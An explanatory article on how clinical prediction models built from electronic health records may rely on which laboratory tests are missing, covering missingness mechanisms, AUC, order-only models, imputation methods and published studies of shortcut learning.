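# Testing whether a clinical prediction model relies on which laboratory tests are missing

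## Laboratory panels, missing results and shortcut learning

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that estimates the risk that a patient has a disease or will develop one. Many such models use routine blood test results, and researchers build them from electronic health records, which hospitals and clinics keep for treatment and billing. These records lack many test results because doctors order a test when they see a reason for it, so which results are missing can reflect what a doctor suspected. A model trained on such records may come to rely on which results are missing as well as on the measured values. One common way to check for this is to run the finished model on patients with few or no missing results and see whether it predicts as well as before.

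### What a blood panel contains

A blood panel is a group of measurements that a doctor orders as a single item. The complete blood count measures the number and average size of the red cells, the haemoglobin they carry, and the numbers of white cells and platelets. The comprehensive metabolic panel measures substances dissolved in the blood, including glucose, salts such as sodium and potassium, creatinine (which builds up when the kidneys work poorly) and enzymes that leak out of damaged liver cells. Researchers call each measured quantity a marker.

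These two panels make up most of what doctors order. Beaulieu-Jones, Lavage and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records*, analysed outpatient results for 602,366 patients of the Geisinger Health System in Pennsylvania. Of the 28 most common measurements, 24 were blood-count or metabolic markers and the other four were blood fats such as cholesterol. They also ranked all 143 laboratory measures from most to least common and counted how many patients had every test down to each rank. Beyond about the thirtieth rank, almost no patients had them all. Complete panels, which have a value for every marker a model uses, can therefore be rare when the model uses many markers. An evaluator may have to accept near-complete panels, which have values for at least a set minimum number of those markers.

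### Why a result may be absent

Laboratory results are often missing because nobody ordered the test. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Overmars, Niemantsverdriet and colleagues (2022), from the hospital laboratory in Utrecht, treat the decision not to order a test as informative, because the doctor most likely did not expect the result to help.

Other gaps have little to do with medical judgement. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out that patients go to more than one health system, so each system holds only part of their records. Singh, Chaganti and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based identification of patients at increased risk of cancer*, attribute some of the gaps in their American records to lack of awareness, insurance coverage and reimbursement. The laboratory may close at night, and results from home tests may never reach the hospital's database. When a laboratory renames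 a test, the database may start a new column, and the old and new columns will each look partly empty until somebody merges them. Overmars and colleagues also describe results beyond an analyser's measuring range, which the software may store as text in a different place from the numbers.

When a result is missing because of a decision about the patient, what its absence means varies from test to test. The examples below come from Overmars and colleagues.

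| Test with no result | Likely reason | What the gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation | The patient had no fever | A normal value |
| Antibodies to herpes zoster, the virus behind shingles | The patient plainly had shingles, so the doctor needed no confirmation | An abnormal value |
| Free T4, a thyroid hormone, where the record does hold thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) | The laboratory measures free T4 only if TSH is out of range | A normal value |
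| Haemoglobin, which doctors order to confirm anaemia | No order | Either a normal or an abnormal value |
| Haematocrit, where the record does hold haemoglobin | Doctors cannot order one without the other | A failed measurement |

Laboratory specialists offer these expectations as a starting point for discussion with clinicians and did not count how often each one holds. The expectations are still enough to rule out treating every missing test as a sign of health. In the shingles example, a missing test suggests illness. In the free T4 example, the missing result would mean much less without a TSH result in the record.

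It therefore helps to consider all of a patient's missing tests together. The missingness pattern records which tests a patient has and lacks, regardless of the results, with 1 for a test that is present and 0 for one that is absent. For C-reactive protein, TSH and free T4, in that order, a patient with only TSH has the pattern (0, 1, 0). Fifteen markers allow 32,768 different patterns, but far fewer occur in practice because the tests in a panel arrive together.

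Informative missingness means that the pattern of missing values is associated with the outcome. If Y = 1 stands for having the disease and R for the pattern, then P(Y = 1 | R) differs from P(Y = 1) for at least some patterns. In *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe two patients. One has a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest. The other has no reading, because the pressure stayed in the normal range and neither patient nor doctor saw a need to check it. Someone who knew only which patient had a reading could guess who was less well. Sisk and colleagues prefer the term "informative presence" because nobody had intended to take the second patient's reading, which makes "missing" slightly inaccurate.

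### Three mechanisms behind the gaps

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of observing a value depends on. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the three standard mechanisms and stress that all are idealised and that real records fall somewhere in between.

Values are **missing completely at random** when the chance of observing them does not depend on the values or on anything else about the patient, for example when a courier drops a tray of blood tubes. The remaining results are then a random sample of all the results. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe this situation as rare in practice.

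Values are **missing at random** when the chance of observing them may depend on other recorded facts but, given those facts, doesn't depend on the missing value itself. Despite the name, the gaps may follow a very regular pattern. Cholesterol is a plausible example. Guidelines recommend cholesterol screening according to age, sex and body mass index, and in the Geisinger data those three facts predicted who had a result. If they account for all of the ordering, then among people of the same age, sex and body mass index, those without a test have the same distribution of cholesterol levels as those with one.

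Values are **missing not at random** when the chance of observing them depends on the value itself, even after allowing for everything else in the record. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give the example of rheumatoid factor, an antibody whose level rises with the presence and severity of rheumatoid arthritis. Doctors usually order the test only for patients with some sign of the disease, so people with high levels are more likely to have a recorded result.

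The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let X be the value of a test, Z everything else in the record, and R = 1 if the laboratory measured X. Then:

- missing completely at random: P(R = 1 | X, Z) = P(R = 1)
- missing at random: P(R = 1 | X, Z) = P(R = 1 | Z)
- missing not at random: P(R = 1 | X, Z) still changes with X when Z is fixed

All three definitions concern the link between whether a result is missing and what its value would have been. Informative missingness concerns the link between whether a result is missing and the outcome. Suppose doctors order cholesterol tests mostly for older people, and older people have more heart disease. A missing cholesterol result will then go with a lower risk of heart disease, even if the values are missing at random, meaning here that whether the result is missing adds no information about cholesterol once age is known. So arguing that the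 data are missing at random does not show that a model will be unable to use missingness to predict the outcome.

### AUC and the likelihood ratio

The AUC, also written AUROC or c-statistic, is one of two common measures of accuracy in this field. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose a model scores two patients with a disease 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without it 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. These patients form six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The model scores the sick patient higher in every pair except the one scored 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1.

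The AUC depends on both the model and the group of patients it is tested on. If the healthy patient scored 0.7 is removed from the group, the AUC rises from 0.83 to 1, although the model is the same.

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, so the odds before any test are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A test is positive in 16 of the 20 patients with the disease (80%) and 196 of the 980 without it (20%). The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 80% divided by 20%, which is 4. Among patients with a positive result, the odds of disease are 16 to 196, or about 1 to 12, which is four times the odds before the test. Their probability of disease is about 7.5%, up from 2%.

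The same arithmetic applies to whether a test was ordered at all. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 patients, doctors had ordered another test for 18 of the 20 with the disease and for 490 of the 980 without it. Having the test on file then has a likelihood ratio of 90% over 50%, or 1.8, and lacking it has one of 10% over 50%, or 0.2. A model given only whether the test was ordered, and not its result, would reach a respectable AUC of 0.70 on these invented numbers.

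Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used the AUC to measure how far missing laboratory results are from random. For each of 143 tests, they trained a model to predict whether a patient had a result, using the patient's other results but excluding tests from the same panel, which would have given the answer away. If results were missing completely at random, these models would score close to 0.5. Only 38 of the 143 scored below 0.55, and the average for the 30 or so most common tests was 0.82. They took the high scores as a sign that results for the common tests are mostly missing at random, because the recorded data predicted so well which tests patients had. That inference is reasonable but not secure, since whether a result is missing could still depend on its value, even after accounting for the recorded data. As they acknowledge, proving this would require measuring some of the missing values.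 The scores do show that the tests these patients received were closely related to the other data in their records.

### Shortcut learning and how to test for it

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. A shortcut is hard to notice because the test data usually come from the same place as the training data, so it works on both. Predictions get worse later, when the cue the model relies on becomes less closely linked to the outcome.

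A missing-measurement shortcut is a model's use of the missingness pattern in place of the measured values, in a way that may fail when ordering habits change. Habits could change because of the model itself. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, warns that once a model is in use and clinicians know which variables predict the outcome, the reasons for missing data may shift, and the model's performance may suffer. (Whether a model that uses gaps is always at fault is a separate question, since the gaps do contain real information.)

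The usual way to test for a shortcut is to hold the suspected cue constant. If every patient in a group has the same value of the cue, the cue cannot help separate the sick from the healthy, and any remaining accuracy must come from something else. In the invented example above, the model whose only input was whether an order existed would give all 508 patients with an order the same score, so its AUC among them would be exactly 0.5.

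Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) applied this method to hip fractures in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They trained a model that detected fractures on hip X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The same kind of model could also identify from the X-ray which scanner had taken it (AUC 1.00) and, less accurately, whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). Both the scanner and the priority help predict who has a fracture, so the model had cues available besides the broken bone.

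To find out how much those cues mattered, Badgeley and colleagues kept the fracture images from their test data and chose the non-fracture images in different ways:

| How they chose the non-fracture images | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| To match the fracture cases on age and sex | 0.76 |
| To match on all patient traits, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| To match on patient traits and hospital-process variables such as scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

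With everything matched, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The random selection makes this result convincing because it has about the same number of images and the same share of fractures as the matched sets, so neither can explain the drop.

Badgeley and colleagues then tested an earlier fracture model, by Gale and colleagues, in the same way. Its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and fully matched images. A model can evidently pass this kind of test, although the test was less strict for the second model because its data included fewer variables to match on.

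A larger and more recent case comes from cancer pathology. Molecular biomarkers, such as a mutation in the BRAF gene, help doctors choose a treatment, but detecting them normally requires a separate laboratory test. Several groups have trained models to predict them from microscope images of tumour tissue. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined such models in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

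They worried that a model could exploit biomarkers that occur together. BRAF mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. A model could therefore learn what instability looks like and predict BRAF mutations from that, without learning any visible effect of the mutations themselves. It would be right when the two occur together but unreliable when only one is present. Tumour grade, the pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks, could serve as a cue in the same way.

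So the researchers held these cues constant by measuring accuracy separately within subgroups, for example only among high-grade breast cancers or only among tumours with microsatellite instability. The University of Warwick's March 2026 statement, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, reports that accuracy fell substantially within these subgroups but gives no figure. It also reports that the models scored just over 80% on certain prediction tasks, compared with around 75% for tumour grade alone.

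That comparison is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the fall within strata, because two predictors can reach similar scores in different ways. It is still useful in practice because it shows how little the image model added, on those tasks, to a rating that pathologists already make. Any laboratory model whose accuracy is close to what test orders alone would give raises the same question of how much the model adds.

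A model built on blood tests may rely on which results are missing. The complete-panel check tries to hold that pattern constant by re-evaluating the trained model on only the patients with complete or near-complete panels and comparing its accuracy with that for all patients. If accuracy does not drop, the evaluator takes this as a sign that the model did not depend on which results were missing. Singh and colleagues drew this conclusion about their cancer models.

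## How well test orders alone predict outcomes

A model can gain from the pattern of missing tests only if that pattern is linked to the outcome. Researchers have measured the strength of this link by predicting outcomes from which tests were ordered, without using the test results.

### Presence, timing and value in 272 tests

In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) tested how well test orders alone predict survival, using the records of 669,452 patients who visited two large Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006. They included the 272 types of test with numeric results that doctors had ordered for at least 1,000 patients that year, leaving out HIV tests for privacy. The outcome was whether the records listed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

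They first looked only at whether each test was done. For each test, they fitted a logistic regression (a formula that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability) to predict survival from age, sex, race and whether the patient had the test during the year. Having the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, or 86%, after a correction for the number of comparisons. Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and more likely to survive for the other 22. Some of the strongest associations among the 211 were for tests of blood gases such as oxygen and carbon dioxide. The 22 included tests for cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

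With so many patients, even a small association can be statistically significant. Of the patients who had a white cell count, 92.9% were alive three years later, compared with 95.0% of all patients. Having the test was associated with 1.45 times the odds of death after adjusting for age, sex and race. Based on these survival figures, a model given only whether each patient had a white cell count would have an AUC of about 0.58, so a single common order like this one is a weak predictor.

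Agniel and colleagues then compared the timing of tests with their results, including only patients who had each test. For each patient and test, they picked one observation at random and also used the previous observation of the same test if there was one. One model received the values and whether the laboratory had flagged them as high or low. Another received the hour of the day, the day of the week and the number of hours between the two tests. Both also received age, sex and race.

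For 36 of 210 laboratory tests, neither the timing of the test nor its result improved predictions of survival over age, sex and race alone. Among the other 174, timing predicted survival better than results did for 118 tests (68%), and results were better for 56. With readmission within 30 days as the outcome, timing was the better predictor for 56 of 70 tests.

White cell counts show how the timing of a test can help predict survival. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival of 85.4%, lower than patients tested at 4 pm whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the pattern.

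The 68% figure describes when doctors ordered tests for patients who all had them, so it needs careful interpretation here. Much of timing's advantage also came from repeat tests. Without the previous observation, the best single predictor was the hour or day for 118 of 248 tests and the result or its flag for 126. With the previous observation, the interval between tests was the best single predictor more often than any other (76 of 210 tests). A model that receives only the latest value of each marker does not receive that interval. It can use which tests are present, but Agniel and colleagues tested presence one order at a time and did not compare it directly with values. They also kept their models deliberately simple, and they noted that the hour of a test may reflect biology as well as hospital routine, since some markers vary over the day.

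### Models given many orders at once

Later work has combined the orders. A 2026 preprint used MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston teaching hospital, with 305,732 admissions. The researchers trained models on laboratory results and vital signs, on ordering patterns, or on both. These are the AUCs from its supplement, for admissions that the models had not seen in training:

| Outcome | Type of model | Orders | Values | Both |
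|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Gradient boosting | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| | Random forest | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.925 |
| Readmission within 30 days | Gradient boosting | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| | Random forest | 0.688 | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Acute kidney injury | Gradient boosting | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.888 |
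| | Logistic regression | 0.821 | 0.846 | 0.865 |
| | Random forest | 0.820 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| Sepsis | Gradient boosting | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.926 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.897 | 0.912 |
| | Random forest | 0.905 | 0.911 | 0.914 |

Gradient boosting and random forests both combine many decision trees. Models using only test orders never scored more than 0.05 below those using test values, and they scored slightly higher in two of the twelve comparisons. The ordering patterns summarised how often staff took each measurement, which gives a model more information than knowing only whether each result is missing.

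Orders might also predict a diagnosis because the diagnosis requires the test. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury largely from creatinine, for example, so a patient without a creatinine measurement is unlikely to receive that label. When the researchers removed the creatinine orders, the order-only AUC for kidney injury fell from 0.835 to 0.833. Removing the antimicrobial flags that help define sepsis lowered the AUC for sepsis from 0.913 to 0.897, so the definitions seem to explain little of how well orders predict either diagnosis.

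The signal is much weaker with other choices of patients and inputs, even in the same database. A preregistered 2026 study of 65,241 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV predicted sepsis from measures of how intensively staff were treating and monitoring each patient. The AUC was 0.660 with logistic regression and 0.729 with a more flexible tree-based method. Intensive care staff watch every patient closely, so these measures may vary less between patients there than across a whole hospital. Removing them from a fuller model lowered its AUC by only 0.003 in MIMIC-IV, but by 0.076 in a second set of intensive care records, from 208 US hospitals.

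Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, studied VC-MAES, a deep-learning early warning score for patients on general wards. It predicts death, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer to intensive care up to six hours ahead. Of the 6,039 patient encounters in their data, from a South Korean hospital, 217 ended in one of these events. Lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, was missing for about 7% of the patients who had an event and for over 80% of the rest. On those figures, predicting events only from whether a patient had a lactate result would give an AUC above 0.86. That AUC would overstate how well test orders predict events in advance if doctors ordered many of the tests only once the patient was already deteriorating.

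Sim and colleagues also built two experimental models with the same architecture as VC-MAES. One used five vital signs and age, and had an AUC of 0.831. The other added a yes/no indicator of whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, and had an AUC of 0.849. The gain is modest, but the indicator is only one piece of information, and the vital signs may already reflect much of what worried the doctor.

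The researchers then changed how VC-MAES fills in missing results (imputation). By default, the model carries forward the patient's last value, or inserts a normal value if there is none.

| What VC-MAES received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Recorded results, with normal values in the gaps (the default) | 0.918 |
| Vital signs and age only, with normal values for everything else | 0.896 |
| Recorded results, with random values in the gaps, drawn from near the average for tested patients with the same outcome | 0.883 |
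| Recorded results, with gaps filled by MICE, a method that predicts each missing value from the other data | 0.827 |

Sim and colleagues suggest that filling in missing results with realistic values hides which patients doctors had chosen not to test. The filled-in values must also have misled the model, because both alternative methods did worse than withholding the laboratory results altogether. The risk scores are consistent with this. When random values replaced the missing results, the average score barely changed for patients who had an event (52.6 to 52.8) but rose from 7.7 to 10.6 for the others. Many of those others had gone untested because they looked well, and the random values made them resemble patients whom a doctor had thought worth testing.

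Adding explicit indicators for missing results had a larger effect on a liver disease task. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis*, studied 672 inpatients at a hospital in Nanchong, China. They replaced each missing value with the marker's median and, in some models, added an indicator of whether each marker had been missing. With the indicators, the AUC rose from 0.754 to 0.841 for Extra Trees (a relative of the random forest), from 0.740 to 0.836 for a support vector machine and from 0.797 to 0.822 for gradient boosting. The test group had only 135 patients, so each AUC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.07, and the true gains could be much smaller or larger.

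The indicators for AFP and PIVKA-II were among the most useful. Doctors use both tests to look for liver cancer, which cirrhosis makes more likely, so an order for either test may reflect cirrhosis that the doctor had already diagnosed. Yang and colleagues had also excluded anyone with fewer than 40 laboratory measurements, but the remaining missing results still helped prediction. Missing results can therefore be informative even in patients who have most of their results.

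### How to build an order-only model

An order-only model receives only which tests doctors ordered, or when, and never a result. An evaluator who wants to check an existing prediction model can build one as follows:

1. Keep the outcome, the patients and the moment of prediction the same as for the existing model. Count only orders that doctors placed before that moment, because later ones may be a response to the outcome itself.
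2. Replace every result with 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Delete anything that depends on a result, such as a high or low flag or a risk score. If the existing model can see when or how often patients had tests, include that too.
3. Fit the model on the training patients, preferably with the same type of model as the original. It should be able to learn from combinations of tests. The two sepsis figures from intensive care, 0.660 and 0.729, show how much a simpler method can miss.
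4. Calculate the AUC, with a confidence interval, on patients who played no part in the fitting.
5. Fit another model on age and sex alone, and a third on age, sex and orders. Older people tend to have more tests and more disease, so some of what the orders predict may be age.

The order-only model estimates P(Y = 1 | R), the probability of the outcome given the missingness pattern, and uses it as the patient's score. No score based on R alone can have a higher AUC than the true probability. If that probability is the same for every pattern, the AUC is 0.5.

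Test orders can reveal some results even when the values are withheld. For example, if a laboratory measures free T4 only when TSH is abnormal, the presence of a free T4 test shows that TSH was abnormal. A high AUC from orders alone can therefore partly reflect patients' biology.

### What a low AUC rules out

An AUC close to 0.5 is evidence against a shortcut through the features that the order-only model received. If those features don't help predict the outcome, training is unlikely to make the existing model rely on them. This evidence is weak if the confidence interval is wide or the order-only model is not flexible enough to detect a signal.

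The result does not cover features that the evaluator left out. For example, *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that BEACON, a model that raises alarms for circulatory failure, partly used how recently doctors had ordered a laboratory test as a stand-in for clinical concern. Offline tests during its development had not detected this. An order-only model with a yes-or-no input for each test would also miss it, because two patients can have the same tests on file and differ only in how old the results are.

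An order-only model can also miss a gap whose meaning depends on another test's result. Suppose that 400 patients all have a first test and doctors order a second for half of them. After a normal first result, doctors order the second test only if something still worries them. After an abnormal one, they skip it for patients who are so plainly ill that treatment cannot wait. The numbers are invented:

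| First test | Second test | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ordered | 100 | 20 |
| Normal | Missing | 100 | 10 |
| Abnormal | Ordered | 100 | 30 |
| Abnormal | Missing | 100 | 40 |

Fifty of the 200 patients who had the second test have the disease, as do 50 of the 200 who didn't. The order-only model therefore has an AUC of exactly 0.5. A model given the result of the first test has an AUC of 0.63. Adding whether the second test is missing raises its AUC to 0.67, even though that information doesn't predict the disease on its own.

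One way to look for such effects is to compare a model that has only the results with one that also has the missingness indicators, as Yang and colleagues did in their liver study. If adding the indicators improves prediction, the gain can reveal combinations that an order-only model cannot represent. If it doesn't, the comparison is less conclusive, because the way the software fills the gaps may already give the first model information about which results are missing.

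### What a high AUC leaves open

A high order-only AUC shows that the existing model could use test orders as a shortcut, but not that it does. The measured values may lead to much the same predictions, because doctors order more tests for very ill patients, who also tend to have abnormal results.

Test orders and test results carry overlapping information, so a model can rely heavily on orders without needing them. In *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories*, Kudamala, Kuruvikkattil and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict walking difficulties, falls and similar problems in 297,861 participants in a US research programme. For each of twelve laboratory and bodily measurements, the model received the average, the variability, the trend and the number of times staff had taken the measurement. By SHAP, a method that divides each prediction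 among the inputs, the counts were the most important inputs, led by the number of sodium tests. Yet a model without any counts had an AUC of 0.789, compared with 0.797 for the full model.

Kudamala and colleagues concluded that the model mainly uses changes in the body. The small drop shows that other inputs can largely replace the counts, but the original model may still have used them, as the SHAP ranking suggests. Some of the replacement information may also have come from test ordering. For example, a patient with only one sodium result has no trend to calculate, so the remaining inputs still partly reflect how often that patient had the test.

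The MIMIC-IV preprint shows the same overlap. Adding test orders to test values raised the gradient boosting model's AUC for sepsis only from 0.924 to 0.926, but ordering features accounted for 18% to 41% of the combined model's SHAP total, depending on the patient group. Judging by the gain in AUC alone would therefore understate how much the model relied on the orders.

*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument against treating the difference between two AUCs as the contribution of biology. For death in hospital, that would mean subtracting 0.905 from 0.932 and crediting the test values with 0.027. If doctors' decisions to order a test depend on what its value is likely to be, nobody can work out from the records what the untested patients' values would have been. Different assumptions about those values fit the same records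 equally well but lead to different answers about how much biology contributes.

In an example of this, a test has two possible results and an outcome either happens or does not. A yes/no outcome holds at most one bit of information. The test's result and whether it was ordered together provide 0.247 bits about the outcome under one assumption about the untested patients, and 0.556 bits under another. Both assumptions are consistent with everything in the records, so more records of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

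A model described as using "values" may also be using test orders, because a value is recorded only when somebody ordered the test. If the database stores -1 for every missing result, for example, the column of values also shows who had the test. Shahin and colleagues measure information in bits rather than AUC, but this difficulty affects any comparison of values with orders. They also point out that restricting the analysis to patients who had the test removes the ordering signal, so the analysis cannot show how much values and orders each contribute across all patients.

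## How a model can detect a missing result

Most prediction models need a number for every marker, so their developers must decide what to supply when a result is missing. With most of the usual choices, a model can still detect that the result was missing. Suppose a 61-year-old woman's doctor orders a complete blood count and a basic metabolic panel. Unlike the comprehensive panel, the basic one leaves out the liver tests and albumin, a protein that the liver makes and whose level often falls in serious illness. Her haemoglobin is 130 g/L and her calcium is 2.35 mmol/L, but she has no albumin result.

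### An explicit indicator

The most direct way for a model to detect a missing albumin result is through a missingness indicator, an extra input that is 1 if the result is missing and 0 if it is present. When the result is missing, the model receives a placeholder such as 0 in the albumin column and a 1 in the indicator column, so it doesn't have to infer that the result is missing.

How a model can use the indicator depends on the type of model. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) shows that a linear model can use it only to replace every missing result of a test with the same fixed value. Suppose the model adds −0.05 to a patient's score for every g/L of albumin, and −2.2 if albumin is missing. A measured albumin of 44 g/L, which is a healthy value, adds −0.05 × 44 = −2.2, the same as a missing result. In general, if w is the weight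 on albumin and θ is the weight on the indicator, the model treats every missing albumin as a result of θ/w.

A neural network can treat the same missing value differently in different patients. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a missing heart rate, which could mean that one patient had gone for a walk and another was having an emergency.

They tested this on 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles, predicting 128 diagnoses from 13 kinds of measurement. The LSTM in the table is a neural network that processes the record hour by hour. The figures are AUCs averaged over the diagnoses:

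| Inputs | Logistic regression | Simple neural network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, with zeros in the gaps | 0.724 | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| Values, with the last result carried forward | 0.746 | 0.771 | 0.806 |
| Values with zeros, plus indicators | 0.727 | 0.771 | 0.825 |
| Indicators only | 0.692 | 0.732 | 0.783 |

Adding indicators to the zero-filled values barely helped logistic regression, which is a linear model, but clearly helped both networks.

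Models can also use indicators in place of test results. In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) used a variable-selection method to choose predictors of death from the results of 36 laboratory tests and an indicator for each. In data from the first day of intensive care, over 40% of the chosen predictors were indicators. By the third day, the share was 60% or more. Sharafoddini and colleagues suggest that the share rose because doctors run much the same tests on everyone at first and become more selective later.

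### A constant in place of the result

If there is no indicator, the software may fill every gap with the same number, such as zero, the mean, the median or the middle of the normal range. The patient's record then looks complete, but a model can detect the missing result from the repeated number.

Some filled-in values identify missing results more clearly than others. No living patient has an albumin of 0 g/L, so a zero always means a missing result. If the laboratory reports whole numbers and the software fills in a mean of 38.7, no real result will match it either. A median of 39 is more ambiguous because some patients may have a real result of 39. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have no albumin result, and 48 of the other 600 have a measured value of 39. After filling, 448 patients have a value of 39, and 400 of them (89%) had no test. A decision tree can isolate this group with two splits,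 at 38.5 and 39.5.

The results from Los Angeles fit this explanation. The LSTM did slightly better with zeros in the gaps (0.813) than with the patient's last result (0.806), even though zeros are less realistic. Lipton and colleagues point out that a network might learn to recognise exact zeros as gaps, and exact repeats as results carried forward. Logistic regression cannot single out one value in this way, and it did worse with zeros.

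The choice of constant still affects a linear model. Filling every gap with 44 g/L has the same effect on the linear model above as its indicator did. A developer who fills gaps with normal values therefore builds in the assumption that untested patients are healthy, whether or not the model can identify them.

Zeros can also shift a neural network's output before the network has learned anything about gaps. Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, explain that a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, so a zero contributes nothing to the total. In the simplest case, with no non-linear steps and with gaps that occur at random, the average output is

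C × μₓ × μₘ

where μₓ is the average input value, μₘ is the share of inputs that are present and C depends on the weights. The output then changes with the number of tests, unless the inputs average zero, as they do after standardisation.

Yi and colleagues took one patient from a set of intensive care records and hid different random selections of the patient's test results. The predicted probability of death rose with the number of tests left in, although the records showed no such trend. Rescaling each patient's inputs according to how many were present removed the effect, but the zeros used in place of missing results remained, so a network could still learn to recognise them.

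### The branch a decision tree assigns

A decision tree can take missing values as input. Josse (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, recommends a method called "missing incorporated in attribute", which handles missing values whether or not they are informative. For example, when considering a split at an albumin of 35 g/L, the training algorithm tries putting patients without a result on the low side, putting them on the high side, or separating them from everyone who has a result. It keeps the option that best predicts the outcome in the training data.

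Much of the gradient boosting software in common use learns from the training outcomes which branch of a tree should receive patients with a missing value. If most patients without an albumin test in the training data stayed well, the tree may send a new patient without the test down the same branch as people with healthy albumin levels. The model can therefore use the pattern of missing tests even though nobody created an indicator column.

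### A separate model for each pattern

Developers can also avoid filling gaps by fitting a separate model for each pattern of missing results. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2017), in *Missing Data and Prediction*, illustrate this with two markers, which give four patterns: both present, only the first, only the second, or neither. They fit each model only on patients with that pattern. The invented patient's score would come from a formula without albumin, fitted on other patients who had no albumin result.

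The pattern of missing results determines which formula the model uses. Each formula has its own starting level, which reflects how common the outcome is among patients with that pattern. For patients with no results, the formula is their average risk. Alternatively, the formula without albumin can be fitted on everyone who has the other markers, whether or not they have an albumin result. Its starting level then no longer reflects only the patients without an albumin result.

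Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume show that minimizing the average prediction error within each missing-data pattern also minimizes it overall. They warn that this reasoning fails for the AUC, which also compares patients with different patterns. The overall AUC is therefore not an average of the AUCs within the patterns.

Some patterns of missing tests occur in too few patients to fit a separate model for each. *Sharing Pattern Submodels for Prediction with Missing Values* (Stempfle, Panahi and Johansson, 2022) addresses this by using one shared set of weights with a few adjustments for each pattern. The paper also explains why a good model may need to account for the pattern even when it carries no information about the patient's health.

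Suppose albumin and calcium are standardised and have a correlation of 0.6, and the best score when both are measured is −1 × albumin − 0.5 × calcium. If albumin is missing at random, the best guess for it is 0.6 × calcium, so the best weight on calcium changes from −0.5 to −1.1. A model that adjusts its weights like this depends on which tests are missing, but its prediction still comes from the measured calcium, so it isn't taking a missing-measurement shortcut.

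### Values predicted from the other markers

Regression imputation uses the patient's other results to predict the missing one. Suppose a regression on patients with albumin results gives this invented formula:

albumin = 10 + 8 × calcium + 0.08 × haemoglobin

For the patient with no albumin result, it gives 10 + 18.8 + 10.4 = 39.2 g/L. This value is plausible and will differ from one patient to the next, so no repeated number marks the missing results.

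A flexible prediction model can still detect that an albumin result was missing after a formula has filled it in from calcium and haemoglobin. A filled-in value equals the formula's prediction exactly, whereas a real result usually differs from it by a few g/L, because calcium and haemoglobin predict albumin imperfectly. The model can learn this pattern because it receives all three markers.

In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this. With three markers, patients missing one result lie on a surface after filling, patients missing two lie on a curve, and patients missing all three share a single point. For almost all smooth filling formulas, the sets of positions for different patterns overlap so little that a patient's position reveals which results are missing with probability 1. The surfaces may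 be curved, so the result covers more than linear regression.

A sufficiently flexible model trained on enough filled-in data can therefore predict as well as any model that receives the measured values and the pattern of missing ones. This holds whether the values are missing completely at random, at random or not at random. It holds even when each missing value is replaced with the average that the measured results imply, as most imputation methods aim to do.

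The theorem describes what is possible with unlimited data, so it does not show that a model trained on a few thousand patients has learned to find the surfaces. Le Morvan and colleagues note that the best prediction may jump at a surface, which makes it hard to learn. Rounding also makes filled-in values harder to detect, since a real albumin result can happen to match the formula.

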